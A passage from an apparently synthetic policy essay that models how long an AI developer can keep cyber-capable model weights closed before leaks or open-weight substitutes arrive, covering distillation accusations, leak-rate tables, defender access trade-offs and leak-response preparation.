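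Newer estimates are similar. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

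The gap may be shorter for general ability. Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score as each open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

These figures describe how long a model at the closed frontier stays ahead of anything the public can download. A developer that releases open weights is often behind that frontier already, so a rival's open model may catch up with its model much sooner. For example, IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) ("Zhipu opens GLM-5.3 weights") reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 for first place among open models on a general index. Anyone could already download K3 during the two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3.

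For a hacker, though, K3 was probably not an adequate substitute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 scored 32% on a set of 41 exploit-writing tasks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the tasks. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the new model more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks. The tests differ, but the results suggest that the two weeks kept something useful from attackers.

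Another closed model can also narrow the defenders' lead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within weeks AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which performed nearly as well. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos. But OpenAI could still monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, which makes a hosted rival less useful to an attacker than weights on the attacker's own machine. K3 completed the same attack in one of ten attempts that July, and its weights were public by the end of the month.

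### Copying a model through its answers

Guarding the weights does not stop attackers and rivals from using distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns involving millions of queries. White House official Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

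In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since 2024. The companies included Moonshot and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). In an advisory that CyberScoop quoted, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The accusation comes from one side in a commercial and political rivalry, and it does not establish how much of any particular model's ability came from distillation.

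Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this as an explanation for K3's weak results on exploits. That would make sense if the American models had refused to write exploits, since the copier would then have had few examples to learn from. A developer that lets defenders use a hosted model without the usual safeguards should therefore watch those accounts closely, because they can get the answers a copier lacks.

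### Which limit comes first

A closed period stops being useful when the weights leak or a substitute arrives, whichever happens first. Suppose a substitute arrives after 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's July range. A 24-month plan at *L* = 0.05 then gives an average of 4.8 useful months, compared with 14.0 without a substitute. At *L* = 0.5 the average is 1.9 months, only slightly less than without a substitute. Substitutes are therefore the main limit for a developer that guards its weights well, while leaks matter more for one that shares them widely.

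The same change in Commey's race means attackers take 5.5 months on average instead of a year. This raises *s* to about 2.2 and lowers the defenders' chance of winning in a one-year window from 70% to 53%. Adding the fifty leaky recipients lowers it further, to 23%. These results are only a rough check on the baseline because AISI's range is a gap between release dates.

### If the leak rate changes over time

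Leaks may cluster soon after a developer hands out copies or just before launch, as the count of past closed periods suggested, rather than occur at a constant rate. Commey proposes a Weibull distribution for this kind of problem. The chance of going *T* months without a leak is then e^(−(*T*/*θ*)^*k*), where *θ* sets the timescale. The leak rate falls over time if *k* is less than 1 and rises if *k* is greater than 1.

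A developer that would stick to its release date after a leak can still use the same rule and plan for the closed period to end on the day when the chance that no leak has happened falls to *c*/*b*. The table compares three closed periods that each have a 50% chance of going three months without a leak, with *b* again three times *c*.

| Leak rate | *k* | Chance of surviving two weeks | Best planned length |
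|---|---|---|---|
| Falls over time | 0.5 | 76% | 7.5 months |
| Constant | 1 | 90% | 4.8 months |
| Rises over time | 2 | 98% | 3.8 months |

If most leaks happen early in the closed period, cutting it from seven months to four barely lowers the risk, and the developer would do better to share fewer copies. If the risk rises towards launch because hosting companies are receiving files, the developer should send those files as late as testing allows.

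The developer also doesn't know its leak rate. Suppose it thinks *L* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.5. If three months pass without a leak, the chance that it has the lower rate rises from 50% to 79%, because most closed periods with the higher rate would have ended by then. A developer can therefore become more confident the longer it goes without a leak, and should review its plan every month or so instead of fixing the length at the start. This reasoning does not cover quiet theft, which the developer may never notice.

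### Planning by who has the weights

The numbers below are based on illustrative leak rates in the range that past cases suggest, and they leave out substitutes. The last column is for a developer that would keep to its planned release date after a leak, and it assumes that *b* is three times *c*.

| Who has the weights | Assumed leak rate *L* | Chance that a 3-month plan holds | Average length of a 3-month plan | Best planned length |
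|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 0.01 | 97% | 3.0 months | 110 months |
| 5 vetted recipients at 1% each | 0.05 | 86% | 2.8 months | 22 months |
| 50 recipients at 1% each | 0.5 | 22% | 1.6 months | 2.2 months |
| 1,000 researchers at 0.4% each | 4 | Almost none | 8 days | 8 days |

The 110-month figure means only that leaks don't limit the useful length of a closed period for a developer with sole custody. Nobody should plan one that long, because a substitute will probably arrive within the year, and by then law-abiding users will have waited many months. Even at the upper limit of the leak risk for sole custody, 2.9% a month, a six-month closed period would have an 84% chance of ending without a leak. The sensible length for such a developer therefore depends mainly on how long testing and patching take.

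With five vetted recipients, a closed period of several months is feasible, but this result depends heavily on the assumed 1% leak rate per recipient. If each recipient's rate were 5%, the total would be 0.25, and a three-month closed period would end without a leak less than half the time.

A closed period is unlikely to last if many researchers have access to the weights. With a thousand researchers at 0.4% each, two weeks have only about a 16% chance of passing without a leak. A developer that wants to give a thousand outside researchers the weights should treat the day it sends them as the effective release date, and finish its safety work before then.

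Commey recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones such as tested patches and covered open-source software. This fits well with a limited leak rate, because once the defenders have finished, every further day exposes the weights to leaks and keeps users waiting for little benefit. The developer could announce a latest date and publish earlier if the milestones are complete. It should be more careful about extending the delay, since a missed milestone may mean the defenders need different help, not just more time.

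### More defenders also means more possible leakers

Giving copies to more defenders lets more of them work at once, but each new recipient shortens the time everyone can expect to have before a leak. The extended version of Commey's formula combines these two effects. The table uses the baseline rates, a one-year window and a 1% monthly leak rate for each recipient.

| Access | Chance that each defender finishes in time | Expected number who finish |
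|---|---|---|
| 5 defenders with copies | 61% | 3 |
| 50 defenders with copies | 26% | 13 |
| 200 defenders with copies | 9% | 18 |
| 50 defenders using a hosted model | 68% | 34 |

Going from 50 copies to 200 adds only five successful defenders on average, and no number of copies would bring the total above 21. The table also counts every defender equally, which overstates the benefit of expansion. A developer that chooses well will give access to the most important defenders first, such as a browser maker that can protect hundreds of millions of people, so the 200th recipient will add much less than the fifth. Past some point, adding a recipient does more harm by shortening the others' time than it does good.

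*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which examines ways of giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, suggests one way round this. A few trusted security companies could use the model on behalf of hundreds of organisations, giving them some protection without giving them access. But those companies might serve their paying customers first and leave out volunteers who maintain widely used free software.

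Hosted access changes the trade-off more fundamentally, because defenders who never receive the files cannot leak them. The last row of the table shows that if the only leak risk is the developer's own, at 1% a month, 50 hosted defenders do far better than 200 with copies.

The assumption slightly favors hosting, because any account could lead to an access breach, as with Claude Mythos Preview. If breaches were as harmful and as common as leaks, hosting would have no advantage. Hosting has an advantage because the developer can end a breach, so the size of that advantage depends on how quickly the developer notices one.

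Some defenders cannot rely on a hosted model, as Hugging Face found while investigating the July 2026 intrusion into its systems. Commey proposes an emergency mode for identified incident responders, with authorisation for one case at a time, isolated workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Alternatively, responders can run a vetted model themselves, which need not be the one the developer is holding back. Hugging Face managed with an older open-weight model, and using one does not raise the new model's leak rate.

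### Preparing for the day of a leak

Preparing for a leak costs little compared with training a model, but most preparations are useless if they start after the leak. The developer needs to name one person, and a deputy, who can act at night or on a weekend.

That person's first job is to find out what has leaked. The developer should keep a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for every version of the weights. A match confirms within minutes that a posted file is genuine, but a mismatch doesn't rule out a real leak, because quantising or converting the weights changes the checksum. The team therefore also needs a way to compare altered copies and read any fingerprints. Meanwhile, other staff should cancel download links and replace passwords, in case the leaker or intruder can still reach newer models.

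The developer should tell defenders about the leak as soon as it is confirmed, or earlier if the evidence is strong. Defenders can then decide which finished fixes to ship at once and which systems to disconnect or watch more closely. Lee's findings are a reason to send updates directly to users where possible, and not to post the repaired code days before the update. The developer can also open the hosted model to more defenders that day, if it has spare computing capacity and those defenders have already signed contracts. The leak mostly removes the usual reason for limiting their number, although misuse through their accounts is still possible.

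Takedown requests are worth sending to the large platforms, with contacts and paperwork ready in advance, because they may delay opportunists for a few days that defenders can use. A request should name the weights, unlike Meta's notice to GitHub, which targeted a download script.

After a leak, the hardest decision is whether to publish the weights officially ahead of schedule. The developer should write down its criteria during the closed period, when nobody is under pressure. If the model is small and thousands of people are already running it, keeping to the original date mostly disadvantages people who obey the licence. An official release also lets the developer supply the latest safeguards and a corrected version, which some users would prefer to an anonymous upload. If the leaked model needs a rack of data-centre chips, or the files are incomplete, waiting another week may still protect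 people, especially if important fixes are about to reach users.

Commey would also have developers list other events that reopen a release decision, including new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and defenders' failure to deploy the protections they promised. The same person can handle these cases using the same criteria. For a developer with sole custody, a substitute is much more likely to appear than a leak, so the developer will probably use this part of the plan rather than the part for leaks.
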